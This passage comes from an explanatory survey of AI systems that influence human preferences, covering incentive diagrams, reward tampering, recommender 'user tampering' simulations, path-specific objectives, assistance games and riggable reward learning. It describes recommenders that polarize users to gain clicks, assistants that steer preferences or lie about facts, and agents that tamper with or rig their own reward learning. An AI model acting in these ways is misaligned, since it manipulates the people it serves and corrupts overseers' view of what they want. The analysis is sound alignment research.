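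An earlier definition, the "intervention incentive" in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), did not require the agent to be able to affect the variable. The incentive exists whenever the agent could score higher if it were able to set the variable at will. By this definition, the recommender has an incentive on θ₀, since someone who was angry from the start would click more. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues objected that a chess program would always have such an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it.

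### Cutting the path

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using predictions made by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The diagram then has no arrow from θ₁ to the utility. The model must predict what the original user, unaffected by earlier posts, would click on, so they suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it alone. In DR-MDP terms, this is close to scoring by initial reward.

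Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) had already used the same method to warn about such fixes in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They studied agents that can alter their own reward functions. In their example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent visits the user's square. The agent can also step on squares that switch the reward for each object between −1 and 1. An ordinary agent does best by setting both rewards to 1 and collecting everything.

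One remedy is to have the agent judge the future by its current reward function. If the agent takes into account that its later choices will follow its later reward function, a path runs from its action, through the later reward function and the later action, to the reward measured by its current function. The agent therefore avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, much as a system scored by initial reward keeps Bob influenced. If the agent instead plans as if its current reward function will guide all its future actions, there is no such path, so it lets the user correct it and collects diamonds.

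This result requires the reward function to have no direct effect on the rest of the world. A designer may be able to arrange that for software, but a person's preferences affect what the person clicks on, buys and says.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) build on this difference in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They define user tampering as a recommender's manipulation of users' opinions to increase engagement over time. The manipulation changes how the user responds but leaves the recommender's reward function the same, such as one point per click. They therefore classify it as tampering with the environment's transitions, not with the reward.

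Several remedies for reward tampering therefore don't carry over, because they assume that the hidden quantity has no effect on what happens next. Rewarding the recommender according to a model of the user's initial preferences could still work, but Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that anyone knows how to keep such a model up to date. If a user becomes interested in politics on their own, a recommender with an old model will keep showing them very little political content.

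They call user tampering "learnable" if the recommender can affect the user's preferences in a way that would raise its expected reward. A recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect preferences.

To see whether a learning algorithm would find such a strategy, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to a single user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They simulated five different users, each with a probability of clicking on each source. For the "strong left" user, these start at 0.4 for left-wing content and 0.1 for each of the others. Whenever a left-wing user sees right-wing content, their probability of clicking on left-wing content is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, but the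 probability is capped at 0.75. Right-wing users respond to left-wing content in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can polarize people.

They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action. They chose the basic version over the neural-network version that industry uses because it provably converges to the best policy. They then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users it followed a pattern:

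1. In roughly the first quarter, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist content and observed the response.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing content, which these users rarely clicked on but which polarized them.
3. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing content and collected the extra clicks.

The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave the centrist user what they already liked, because the simulation had no way to polarize them. It also used the strategy on four users it had not been trained on.

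Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into the simulation, so the results show that an algorithm can discover such an effect, but not how often real recommenders do. Their definition of exploitation would require a second training run in which recommendations have no effect on preferences. They don't report one, and infer exploitation from the pattern of recommendations. The contrast with the centrist user is still good indirect evidence of exploitation.

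A simpler policy earned about as much. It recommended at random for the first ten steps, then always chose the source with the best record so far. On average it would show a left-wing user only about three right-wing items, all by chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training repeatedly led to the manipulative policy when a safer one would have done nearly as well. It also means that manipulation added little reward, which the diagram could not have shown.

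### Path-specific objectives

A designer can also leave the environment unchanged and stop rewarding the agent for effects that run through the person's preferences, instead of replacing real clicks with predicted ones. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for "delicate" parts of the state, such as a user's political beliefs. It is hard to write a good reward for these parts, and an agent can easily harm them if it influences them on purpose.

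The designer picks a default action and estimates how the delicate part would develop after it. Each possible action then gets the score it would earn if the delicate part developed in that way. In the recommender example, with the cooking video as the default, θ₁ is always the preference state of someone who has not yet seen a political clip:

| First recommendation | First click | Second click, preferences respond | Ordinary score | Second click, default preferences | Path-specific score |
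|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking video | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Political clip | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The recommender now starts with the cooking video. The ordinary score for the clip includes an extra 0.6 clicks that come from making the person angry, and the path-specific score leaves them out. This 0.6 is the same number that indicated the control incentive earlier.

But suppose the person already clicks on a first political clip with probability 0.6. The path-specific score is then 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for starting with the clip and 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 for starting with the cooking video. The recommender shows the clip because the person likes it now, and the person still becomes angrier.

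Farquhar and colleagues found a similar result in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users become more interested in whatever they see. They tried three ways of estimating the default preferences: keeping them at their starting values, simulating a recommender that chooses at random, and assuming that each user's favourite topic slowly gains appeal. All three reduced the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender often shows people the same topics, which changes their preferences whether or not the recommender has an incentive to change them.

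Path-specific scoring therefore protects people only if the delicate part is what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. They also admit that stability is hard to prove and could fail, for example, if the content a user finds most interesting also radicalizes them.

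Another of their examples shows what happens after an accidental change. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The long path earns a reward of 1, while the short path earns 10 if it is clear and 0 otherwise. The agent can clear the short path by pushing the person into the river. An ordinary agent does this and gets 10. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates pushing as if the person would still be blocking the path afterward, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river anyway, this agent takes the short path, because it evaluates each new choice from the actual situation.

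Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, and it probably is with ice cream. In a recommender, though, the system will cater to a person's anger once a clip has caused it, even by accident. Natural-shifts reward has the same problem when the AI replans at every step.

The scores are also difficult to estimate. Over more than one step, no experiment can measure them without further assumptions, because the experimenter would have to show someone the clip and also observe how that person would behave with the preferences of someone who hadn't seen it. A designer can calculate the scores in a simulation, but they are only as reliable as the simulation's predictions about real people.

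### Two meanings of "incentive"

Carroll and colleagues define influence incentives to include side effects, such as those of their objective that rewards only randomness. In a diagram of that case, arrows run from the AI's actions to both Bob's preference state and the AI's score, but no arrow runs from Bob's preference state to the score. The AI therefore has an influence incentive but no control incentive on Bob's preferences.

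Derek, the would-be poet, is a less artificial example. If his assistant's score depends only on how his original self rates its encouragement, no path to the score runs through his later preferences, but the best policy still changes them.

A control incentive can also exist without an influence incentive. With real-time reward and a horizon of two steps, the system leaves natural Bob alone and gets a total reward of 20. If Bob became influenced after the first step anyway, the total would be 10 − 100 = −90 if the system did nothing at the second step, or 10 + 100 = 110 if it showed him conspiracy content. Neither equals 20, so the system has a control incentive on Bob's preferences. Its best policy still leaves his preferences alone, because converting him would lose more reward than the system could regain in two steps.

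The argument for focusing on control incentives is that a more capable agent will find more effective ways to act on them. A fix that removes the incentive keeps working as the agent improves, while a fix that blocks one kind of manipulation may not. The path test also requires no inaction policy, although a path-specific objective requires a similar choice of default action. The argument for focusing on influence incentives is that the person changes whether or not the agent benefits. If a recommender reliably radicalizes its users, it matters little to them whether it gained clicks by doing so. Influence incentives are therefore the better guide to whether a system is safe to deploy, but control incentives are more useful for redesigning it, because the diagram shows which arrow to cut.

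### When the path test misleads

A designer who leaves an arrow out of an influence diagram may conclude that a dangerous system is safe. Kasirzadeh and Evans show this with a diagram that contains only recommendations, recorded clicks and rewards. Every path in it runs through recorded clicks, which the designers want the recommender to increase, so nothing looks wrong. They also describe two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appear in the photos. Despite their identical records, the students will probably respond differently to an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a node for hidden interests, and adding it introduces the path that makes user tampering possible.

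Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Agent Incentives* that the designer must know the causal structure, but say that it often follows from the designer's own choices. This is reasonable for the arrows into the utility node, since the designer decides what to reward, but much less convincing for the arrow from a post to a reader's opinions. A cautious designer could add every arrow that might exist, but the test would then find possible incentives almost everywhere.

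As Everitt and colleagues explain in their work on reward tampering, a diagram can rule out a reason to influence something but can't establish one, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. The diagram also doesn't show how large the effect is. Suppose an earlier political clip raised the chance of a click on the second one from 0.3 to 0.31 instead of to 0.9. The diagram would be the same, and the recommender would still have a control incentive on θ₁. But it would gain only 0.01 clicks from that influence, so it would start with the cooking video, which gets 0.2 more clicks at the first step.

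More recently, *MONA* (2025) applied the path test to a training method in which an agent learns from its immediate reward plus approval that reflects longer-term effects, but doesn't plan for later rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can have a control incentive on every later state and reward, while a MONA agent can have one only on the state its action leads to and the rewards for that step. This removes the path in the two-step recommender, where the reward from anger comes later. But if an action can change the person's attitude before they give their approval, the path through that attitude remains.

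*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it derives an agent's incentives from a given causal graph. The paper instead proposes adding an incentive to a running agent and measuring whether its behaviour changes. Such measurements could show how strong an incentive is, which the diagrams do not.

These recommender diagrams also represent the person only as a set of chance nodes. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces a line of models, from multi-agent influence diagrams to structural causal games, in which each agent has its own decisions and utilities. Such a diagram could include a user who notices what the recommender is doing and starts clicking differently, or leaves.

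## What if the AI cannot see the changing preferences?

In the DR-MDP examples, the AI always knows Bob's current preference state. A real assistant sees only what a person says and does, so it has to infer their preference state, which may change before the assistant can use what it has learned.

### Acting on an estimate

The standard model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has the states, actions, transition function and reward function of an MDP, plus a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent never sees the full state, so it keeps a probability distribution over the possible states and updates it after every observation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) cites the classic result that the best policy depends on the past only through this distribution. When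 the hidden part of the state is the preference state θ, the distribution over θ is the AI's estimate of the person's current preferences.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) adds the person as a second player. In its model, now usually called an assistance game, a person and a robot share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the world state, a_H is the person's action and a_R is the robot's. A random draw from a distribution both players know sets the first world state and the parameter θ, but only the person sees θ. Both see the world state and each other's actions. Because the robot gets the same reward as the person, it has a reason to learn θ. It doesn't adopt the person's wants as its own, so a robot that learns that someone wants coffee in the morning should bring the coffee without wanting any itself.

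The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In one example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, a person acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that saw this would probably infer a clear preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.04, and a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50.

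Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP with a single decision-maker, even though the two players have different information and must coordinate. The POMDP's hidden state consists of the world state and θ. There is then a best pair of policies in which the robot's actions depend only on the current world state and its estimate of θ, and the person's actions depend only on those and θ itself. The proof relies on the person's only private information being θ, which is drawn at the start and never changes. If θ drifts, the person gets new private information at every step, and the theorem as stated no longer applies.

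A simpler reduction still works if the person follows a fixed policy. In 2020, Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* that the person can then be treated as part of the environment, so finding the assistant's best response also means solving a POMDP. Letting θ change only requires a rule for how it changes, which a DR-MDP already has in its transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

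### Predict, then correct

Suppose Alice has two preference states. In the soup state she picks soup over pizza 80% of the time, and in the pizza state she picks it 20% of the time. Each day she has a 10% chance of switching states, whatever the assistant does. The assistant updates its estimate b in two steps:

1. It predicts the drift: b̄(θ′) = Σ_θ P(θ′ | θ, s, a) × b(θ).
2. It corrects the prediction using the evidence: b′(θ′) is proportional to P(choice | θ′) × b̄(θ′).

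The first step has an effect only when θ drifts, making the assistant less sure every day. If the assistant is 95% confident that Alice is in the soup state, its confidence the next day is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. Without new evidence, this falls to 79% after two days, 65% after five and 55% after ten, approaching 50%.

The second step can restore the assistant's confidence. If Alice picks soup on the fifth day, which is four times likelier in the soup state than in the pizza state, the odds of the soup state rise from about 1.8:1 to about 7.3:1, and confidence returns to 88%. If she picks pizza, confidence in the soup state falls to 31%. An assistant that assumed a fixed θ would still be 95% sure on the fifth day that she preferred soup, and 83% sure after she picked pizza.

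The difference grows with the amount of old evidence. Suppose both assistants start at 50% and Alice picks soup ten days in a row. The fixed-θ assistant then gives odds of about a million to one in favour of the soup state, and Alice would have to pick pizza ten times to bring them back to even. The other assistant never gives the soup state a probability above about 96%, and two pizzas on consecutive days are enough to make the pizza state more likely.

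Both steps need a model of Alice. The assistant needs a basis for the 10%, and if it sets the figure too high, it will forget things that are still true. The correction also depends on how she chooses in each state. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that in an assistance game this means her whole policy, because what the assistant can learn from an action depends on what she would have done with other preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) found in simulations that when a person is still learning what she likes, an assistant that ignores this can leave her worse off than no assistant.

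### Why questions keep their value

An answer is useful only if it could change what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant gets a reward of 10 for serving the dinner Alice currently prefers and 0 for serving the other, and that her answers are as reliable as her choices, so she names the right dinner 80% of the time. If the assistant is 95% or 86% confident that she prefers soup, asking her once doesn't help it choose that evening's dinner, because soup would still be the more likely preference even if she said pizza. If it is only 65% confident, her answer could change its choice, and serving whatever she names gives an average reward of 8, compared with 6.5 for serving soup without asking.

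*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this reasoning to a household robot. The robot samples possible sets of preferences from its estimate and predicts how a user with each set would answer a question. It then works out how well it could do the task after each answer.

If θ is fixed, the assistant never needs to ask again after one fully reliable answer. If Alice instead has a 10% chance of switching each day, the assistant is 90% sure of her preference one day after such an answer and 82% sure after two. Suppose asking reduces the reward by 1 because it interrupts her, and is worthwhile for that day's dinner whenever the assistant's confidence is below 90%. The assistant then has a reason to ask again by the second day.

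*Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act without being told to, suggests that an assistant should avoid repeating a question unless there is evidence that the preference has changed. This is considerate, but a lack of evidence is reassuring only if a change would have produced some. If Alice eats whatever the assistant serves, she may show no sign that her tastes have changed.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) considers the case where preferences switch at most K times in T rounds and the assistant sees no ambiguity that would lead it to ask before acting. The paper proves that without feedback after it acts, the assistant's expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T, because it keeps acting on an outdated preference. If it corrects itself after the first error following each switch, the number grows only in proportion to K. Even without feedback,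 the prediction step helps somewhat, because the assistant's confidence falls over time and it eventually asks.

How long an answer stays useful depends on how preferences change. In a *PEARL* (2026) experiment, the preferences of three-quarters of simulated users moved towards their opposites over three rounds of training and then stayed put. A method that explored during the change led a greedy method by 3.6 points by the tenth round. The paper leaves out endless drift on the grounds that real preferences settle. Alice always has a 10% chance of switching, so none of her answers stays reliable for long.

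### What happens to old instructions

Alice's first request, to refuse unhealthy food, also becomes weaker evidence of her current preferences as time passes. If she made it in March, the assistant can infer little from it about what she prefers in September unless later evidence has confirmed that preference.

Two recent benchmarks test whether AI models account for preference changes they cannot observe directly. In *HorizonBench* (2026), life events change some of a simulated user's preferences, and a model that still relies on an old value ranks its responses by a reward function that the user no longer has. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) labels a preference "revised" from the time it changes until the user states the new value. During that period, the assistant's estimate is well grounded but wrong. Both benchmarks generate the preferences before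 the conversations. *HorizonBench* explains that researchers cannot establish the right answer from real conversations, because the same conversation fits several histories of preferences.

But the assistant should give old instructions less weight only if Alice's present preferences are the ones that count. Under initial reward, the assistant needs to know θ₀, Alice's preference state at the start, which doesn't change. Suppose again that the assistant starts 95% confident that Alice is in the soup state, waits five days and then sees her pick pizza. Its confidence that she is now in the soup state drops from 65% to 31%, but its confidence that she started there drops only from 95% to 93%. An assistant scored by initial reward would therefore serve soup, and one scored by real-time reward would serve pizza, even though both have the same evidence and the same correct model of Alice.

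### Asking or steering

An assistant can also avoid uncertainty about Alice by changing her. Suppose it is 65% confident that she is in the soup state, and a match between dinner and preferences is again worth 10. It has three options:

- It can serve soup now.
- It can ask her, at a cost of 1, and get a fully reliable answer.
- It can steer her into the soup state, at a cost of 0.5, and then serve soup. It might do this by praising soup all afternoon.

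| Option | New self scores the dinner | Old self scores the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Serve soup now | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Ask, then serve | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Steer, then serve soup | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 | 6.5 − 0.5 = 6 |

If steering takes one step and dinner comes at the next, real-time reward uses her new preferences to score the dinner, so steering is best. Initial reward uses her original preferences, and there is still a 35% chance that she wanted pizza. Asking is therefore best under initial reward, and steering is worse than leaving the uncertainty unresolved.

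The assistant can steer Alice's preferences without knowing what she wanted beforehand. Afterwards, its estimate of her preferences is certain and correct, so a developer who tested how well it predicted them would find no fault, and could not tell from the test whether the assistant had learned Alice's preferences or changed them.

In this example, a developer could solve the problem by reducing the penalty for asking to less than 0.5, so that the assistant would ask. But steering becomes more attractive if its effects last. Suppose Alice never leaves the soup state once the assistant has steered her there. Over ten days, steering once earns 100 − 0.5 = 99.5 under real-time reward, while asking every day with a penalty of 1 earns 100 − 10 = 90.

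Kanwal and Tran propose capping how much a system may shift a person's preferences, both at each step and in total, compared with how those preferences would have developed under a baseline policy. A tight enough cap would rule out steering here, but it is hard to enforce when preferences are hidden. Praising soup changed Alice's preferences completely if she was in the pizza state and not at all if she was already in the soup state, and the assistant doesn't know which state she was in.

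### Influenceable and riggable learning

An AI can also manipulate what it learns without changing anyone. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while already trying to score well on it. It defines a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the whole history of actions and observations.

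A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if it works by discovering facts about the environment. More exactly, each possible environment must fix the probabilities of the reward functions, and the agent's history must matter only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. A process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function, averaged over everything the agent might observe, does not depend on the agent's policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

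Their main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. The banker reward function is easy to satisfy and pays 10, while the doctor reward function pays 1. The same rule has different properties depending on what the child knows about the parents:

- If the parents certainly agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
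- If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But it is influenceable. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent determines the career, so the environment alone doesn't fix the reward function.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child simply chooses the career by choosing whom to ask.

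A riggable process can make an agent act against every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 under the banker reward function, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor reward function. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way. They also proved that the reward functions of any riggable process can be reassigned so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty.

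An unriggable process can still be unsafe. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function normally favours the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

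One of their theorems shows that the stronger property isn't enough either. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent with the same expected reward functions, and so the same best policies. The equivalent process may need strange reward functions. In the case with two independent coin tosses, it assigns 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's whenever both parents would say "banker". An agent with an uninfluenceable process can therefore also lose its chess games on purpose. Someone still has to choose facts that matter, because the definition ensures only that the agent learns about facts.

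### Three ways to avoid learning

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each move gives a reward of -0.1. They trained agents by Q-learning and treated the mother's answer as correct.

When the agent knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it still walked to the mother to hear her answer before going back for the money, and scored 9.5. It would have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money, but the learning process registered the banker reward function only after someone had said "banker".

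When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking them. Its process gave equal weight to both careers until it asked someone, so going to the money scored 4.9. By the correct standard, that policy scored −0.1.

When the answers were independent, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected to earn 5.2, but it earned only 2.45 by the mother's standard.

They tested a remedy that defines the correct reward function as the one the agent would have learned under a default policy, which here was to go straight to the mother. They explain the idea with an envelope. An agent that must maximize the reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. Doing so gains it nothing if it must instead maximize the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on. The modified agent went directly to the money or the stethoscope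 when it knew the mother's answer, and asked her when it didn't.

The remedy needs a default policy, and it makes later correction difficult. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An assistant that has to follow Alice's changes of mind needs such a process.

### Changing the person or changing the estimate

In the career example, neither parent changes their mind. The agent manipulates only which answer it receives, so its estimate can be wrong. In the soup example, Alice's preferences change, and the agent's estimate is right.

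If the assistant has a correct model of how Alice answers, asking her questions can't push its estimate of her preferences in a chosen direction on average. At 65% confidence, the 80% reliable question has about a 59% chance of raising its confidence to 88% and a 41% chance of lowering it to 32%, which averages 65% again. An assistant that could gain by choosing a leading question must therefore be updating incorrectly, for example by taking the answer at face value.

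The prediction step is different because P(θ′ | θ, s, a) can depend on the assistant's action. Praising soup raises the assistant's confidence that Alice prefers soup from 65% to 100% before she has said anything, and the new figure is correct. Learning a person's present preferences is therefore riggable whenever the AI can change them in a way that alters the expected reward function, even if the AI reasons perfectly.

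Learning about θ₀ is uninfluenceable because θ₀ is settled before the AI acts. But the AI may still be able to change the person's later preferences. Derek's assistant could know his original ambition exactly and still make him a miserable poet. In an uninfluenceable DR-MDP, by contrast, the AI cannot influence the preferences themselves. A designer who wants to prevent the assistant from influencing either Alice's preferences or its own estimate of them has to check for both properties.

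### What researchers have solved so far

Researchers have made most of their progress on assistance games with a fixed θ. For years, they worked in small grids with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. The plan is θ, and it has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values. The reward is 1 for a correct block and −1 for an incorrect one.

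They first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. It has to learn to guess the plan and to act on its guesses at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Early in training, most of its blocks are wrong, so it learns to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. A neural network predicts the rewards and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses the predictions to choose what to do. In tests with a simulated builder and 1,000 episodes using unfamiliar houses, the results were:

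| Assistant | House completed | Builder's block actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

In a study with real people, the assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. This is strong evidence that assistance games can work with an enormous number of possible goals. But Laidlaw and colleagues draw θ once per episode and keep it fixed. If the assistant builds a wall too high and the person removes a block, the assistant removes the other excess blocks too, because it treats the correction as information about a plan that existed from the start. That assumption is reasonable for one house, but the study doesn't test how the assistant handles a lasting change of mind.

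*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) also keeps θ fixed, but neither player necessarily sees the whole world state. This makes the best pair of policies far harder to find in general. The paper proves that even an assistant that shares a person's goals perfectly may have a reason to hide information from that person, either to signal something it knows or to simplify a choice for someone who makes more mistakes when given all the facts.

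The third reason to hide information is to learn the person's preferences. Suppose Alice can see that the pizza is burnt. She picks soup whatever her preferences are, so the assistant learns nothing about them. If the assistant hides the burnt crust, her choice reveals her taste. This incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant what she prefers, which is another reason to make it easy for the assistant to ask.

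Other recent models do let the hidden state change. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) studies a robot that shares control with a person whose goal changes as they work. The robot uses a particle filter, which approximates the two-step update with a collection of guesses about the person's goal. It first updates each guess to allow for a change in the goal, then gives more weight to the guesses that fit what the person does. These changes are usually easier to handle than Bob's because the person's underlying preference often stays the same. For example, someone who opens an oven and then takes out a dish probably wanted dinner the whole time.

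*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows θ to change in every round. The person sees the new θ and acts, the assistant responds to that action, and both then see the reward. The paper's algorithms run efficiently, and as the number of rounds grows, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction.

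But the whole sequence of preferences must be fixed before the first round, so the assistant cannot influence it. The two benchmarks in which users' preferences change make a similar assumption. In *HorizonBench*, life events cause the changes, and *Adaptive Personalization* specifies each change before the conversation begins.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show what can go wrong without this restriction. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the person can send only two signals, and the person and assistant together earn 1 whenever the assistant identifies the current preference. For any sequence of preferences, the best fixed policies in hindsight would have been right at least two-thirds of the time, because they could ignore the rarest preference. But an adversary who knows how the person and assistant have learned to play can always choose a preference that they will identify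 at most half the time. They then earn at least one-sixth less per round, on average, than the best fixed policies would have, however long they play.

A person whose preferences respond to an assistant is not usually trying to defeat it. If Alice comes to like whatever the assistant serves, she becomes easier to satisfy. The result therefore shows only that a guarantee of success needs some assumption about how people respond, not that an assistant must fail with people it can influence. Even such a guarantee would not prevent steering if it used the same measure of success, because an assistant can score well on that measure, as on dynamic regret, by satisfying preferences it caused.

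## Can a change in values be told apart from a change in beliefs or self-knowledge?

If Alice switches from soup to pizza, her values may not have changed. She may have read that the soup is very salty, or tried a pizza and found that she likes it. A DR-MDP can record a change in values, beliefs or self-knowledge as a move from one preference state to another, because θ covers anything in a person that affects how they evaluate an event. A designer has to tell these changes apart to treat someone who was misled differently from someone who changed their mind.

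### One switch and three explanations

Suppose someone chooses between two lunches every day. Lunch A is familiar and always worth 5 to them. They take A for some weeks, then switch to lunch B from a new café. At least three explanations fit:

- Their values have changed. They always knew what B was like, but its features used to be worth 3 to them and are now worth 8.
- They have learned new facts. B is worth 10 to them if the café is good and 0 if it isn't. They used to think the chance of a good café was 0.3, which made B worth 3 on average. Reviews have raised the chance to 0.8, which makes B worth 8.
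- They have discovered a taste. They knew everything about B except whether they would like it, and it is worth 10 if they do and 0 if they don't. They put the chance at 0.3 until A sold out one day and they had to try B. They enjoyed it, and now put the chance at 0.8.

In each case the value of B goes from 3 to 8 while A stays at 5. Under Boltzmann rationality with β at 1, the person picks B about 12% of the time before the change and 95% after it. These rates are the same in every case, so someone who sees only the choices can't tell which explanation is true.

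A designer could learn more by running two tests before the switch, for example on similar people who still prefer A. The designer first shows them the reviews. Once they know the facts, the designer gives them a free lunch from the café. The order matters because a first lunch at B teaches people about the café as well as about their own tastes. The table gives the lunch they would usually choose after each test:

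| Explanation | After the reviews | After the reviews and a free lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Changed values, for reasons unrelated to eating B | A | A |
| New facts | B | B |
| Discovered taste | A | B |
| Acquired taste | A | B |

One choice is not proof, because people choose with some randomness. If the designer initially considers new facts and changed values equally likely explanations, and the person picks B after reading the reviews, the odds become about 8 to 1 in favour of new facts.

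The tests can also affect what they measure. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate rather than its mortality rate, although the probabilities were the same. The wording of the reviews could therefore change how people evaluate B, even if every review is accurate.

The last two rows of the table are the same. For someone with an acquired taste, the lunch itself created the liking for B. To separate this from a discovered taste, the designer would have to know whether the person would have enjoyed B a month earlier, but a person can have their first lunch at a café only once. Ratings of each lunch help a little. A person who discovers a taste should enjoy the first lunch about as much as the tenth, while a person who acquires one should enjoy it more each time. But rising ratings could also come from someone who is slow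 to recognize what they enjoy.

In practice, a change in values may be especially hard to tell apart from a change in self-knowledge. People with weak initial preferences are the most likely to value an option more after choosing it, and they also have the most to discover about their own tastes.

### Deception and the choice of objective

The distinction between facts and values affects what an AI should do. Suppose an assistant knows whether the café is good, and can either say nothing or tell the person the café is good. If it says nothing, the person has lunch A, worth 5. If it says the café is good, the person believes it with probability 0.8 and has lunch B. A reward learner that doesn't separate beliefs from values would infer that the reward for B had risen from 3 to 8, whether the assistant told the truth or lied.

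Carroll and colleagues suggest an objective that scores every event as the person would if their beliefs were correct. The table compares it with two of the earlier objectives. Each number is the score lunch B would get after the assistant recommended it, and the assistant makes the recommendation if that score is above 5.

| Objective | The café is good | The café is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 3 | 3 |
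| Real-time reward | 8 | 8 |
| Reward under correct beliefs | 10 | 0 |

An assistant that maximizes initial reward withholds a useful fact, and one that maximizes real-time reward lies whenever the café is bad. Only the objective with correct beliefs makes the assistant tell the truth about a good café and say nothing about a bad one.

This objective doesn't help if the assistant changes the person's values instead. Suppose the person already knows everything about B, and the assistant spends weeks making flattering remarks about people who eat there, until B's features are worth 8 to the person instead of 3. The learned reward function changes exactly as it did before, but there is no false belief to correct. The designer still has to choose whether to use the person's original value of 3 or the new value of 8.

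Including beliefs in the preference state also gives misinformed people a veto under ParetoUD. Suppose the person wrongly believes that the café is good and eats there every day. If the assistant tells them the truth, they will go back to A. The misinformed self scores A at 5 and B at 8, so by those scores telling the truth is worse than inaction, and ParetoUD forbids it.

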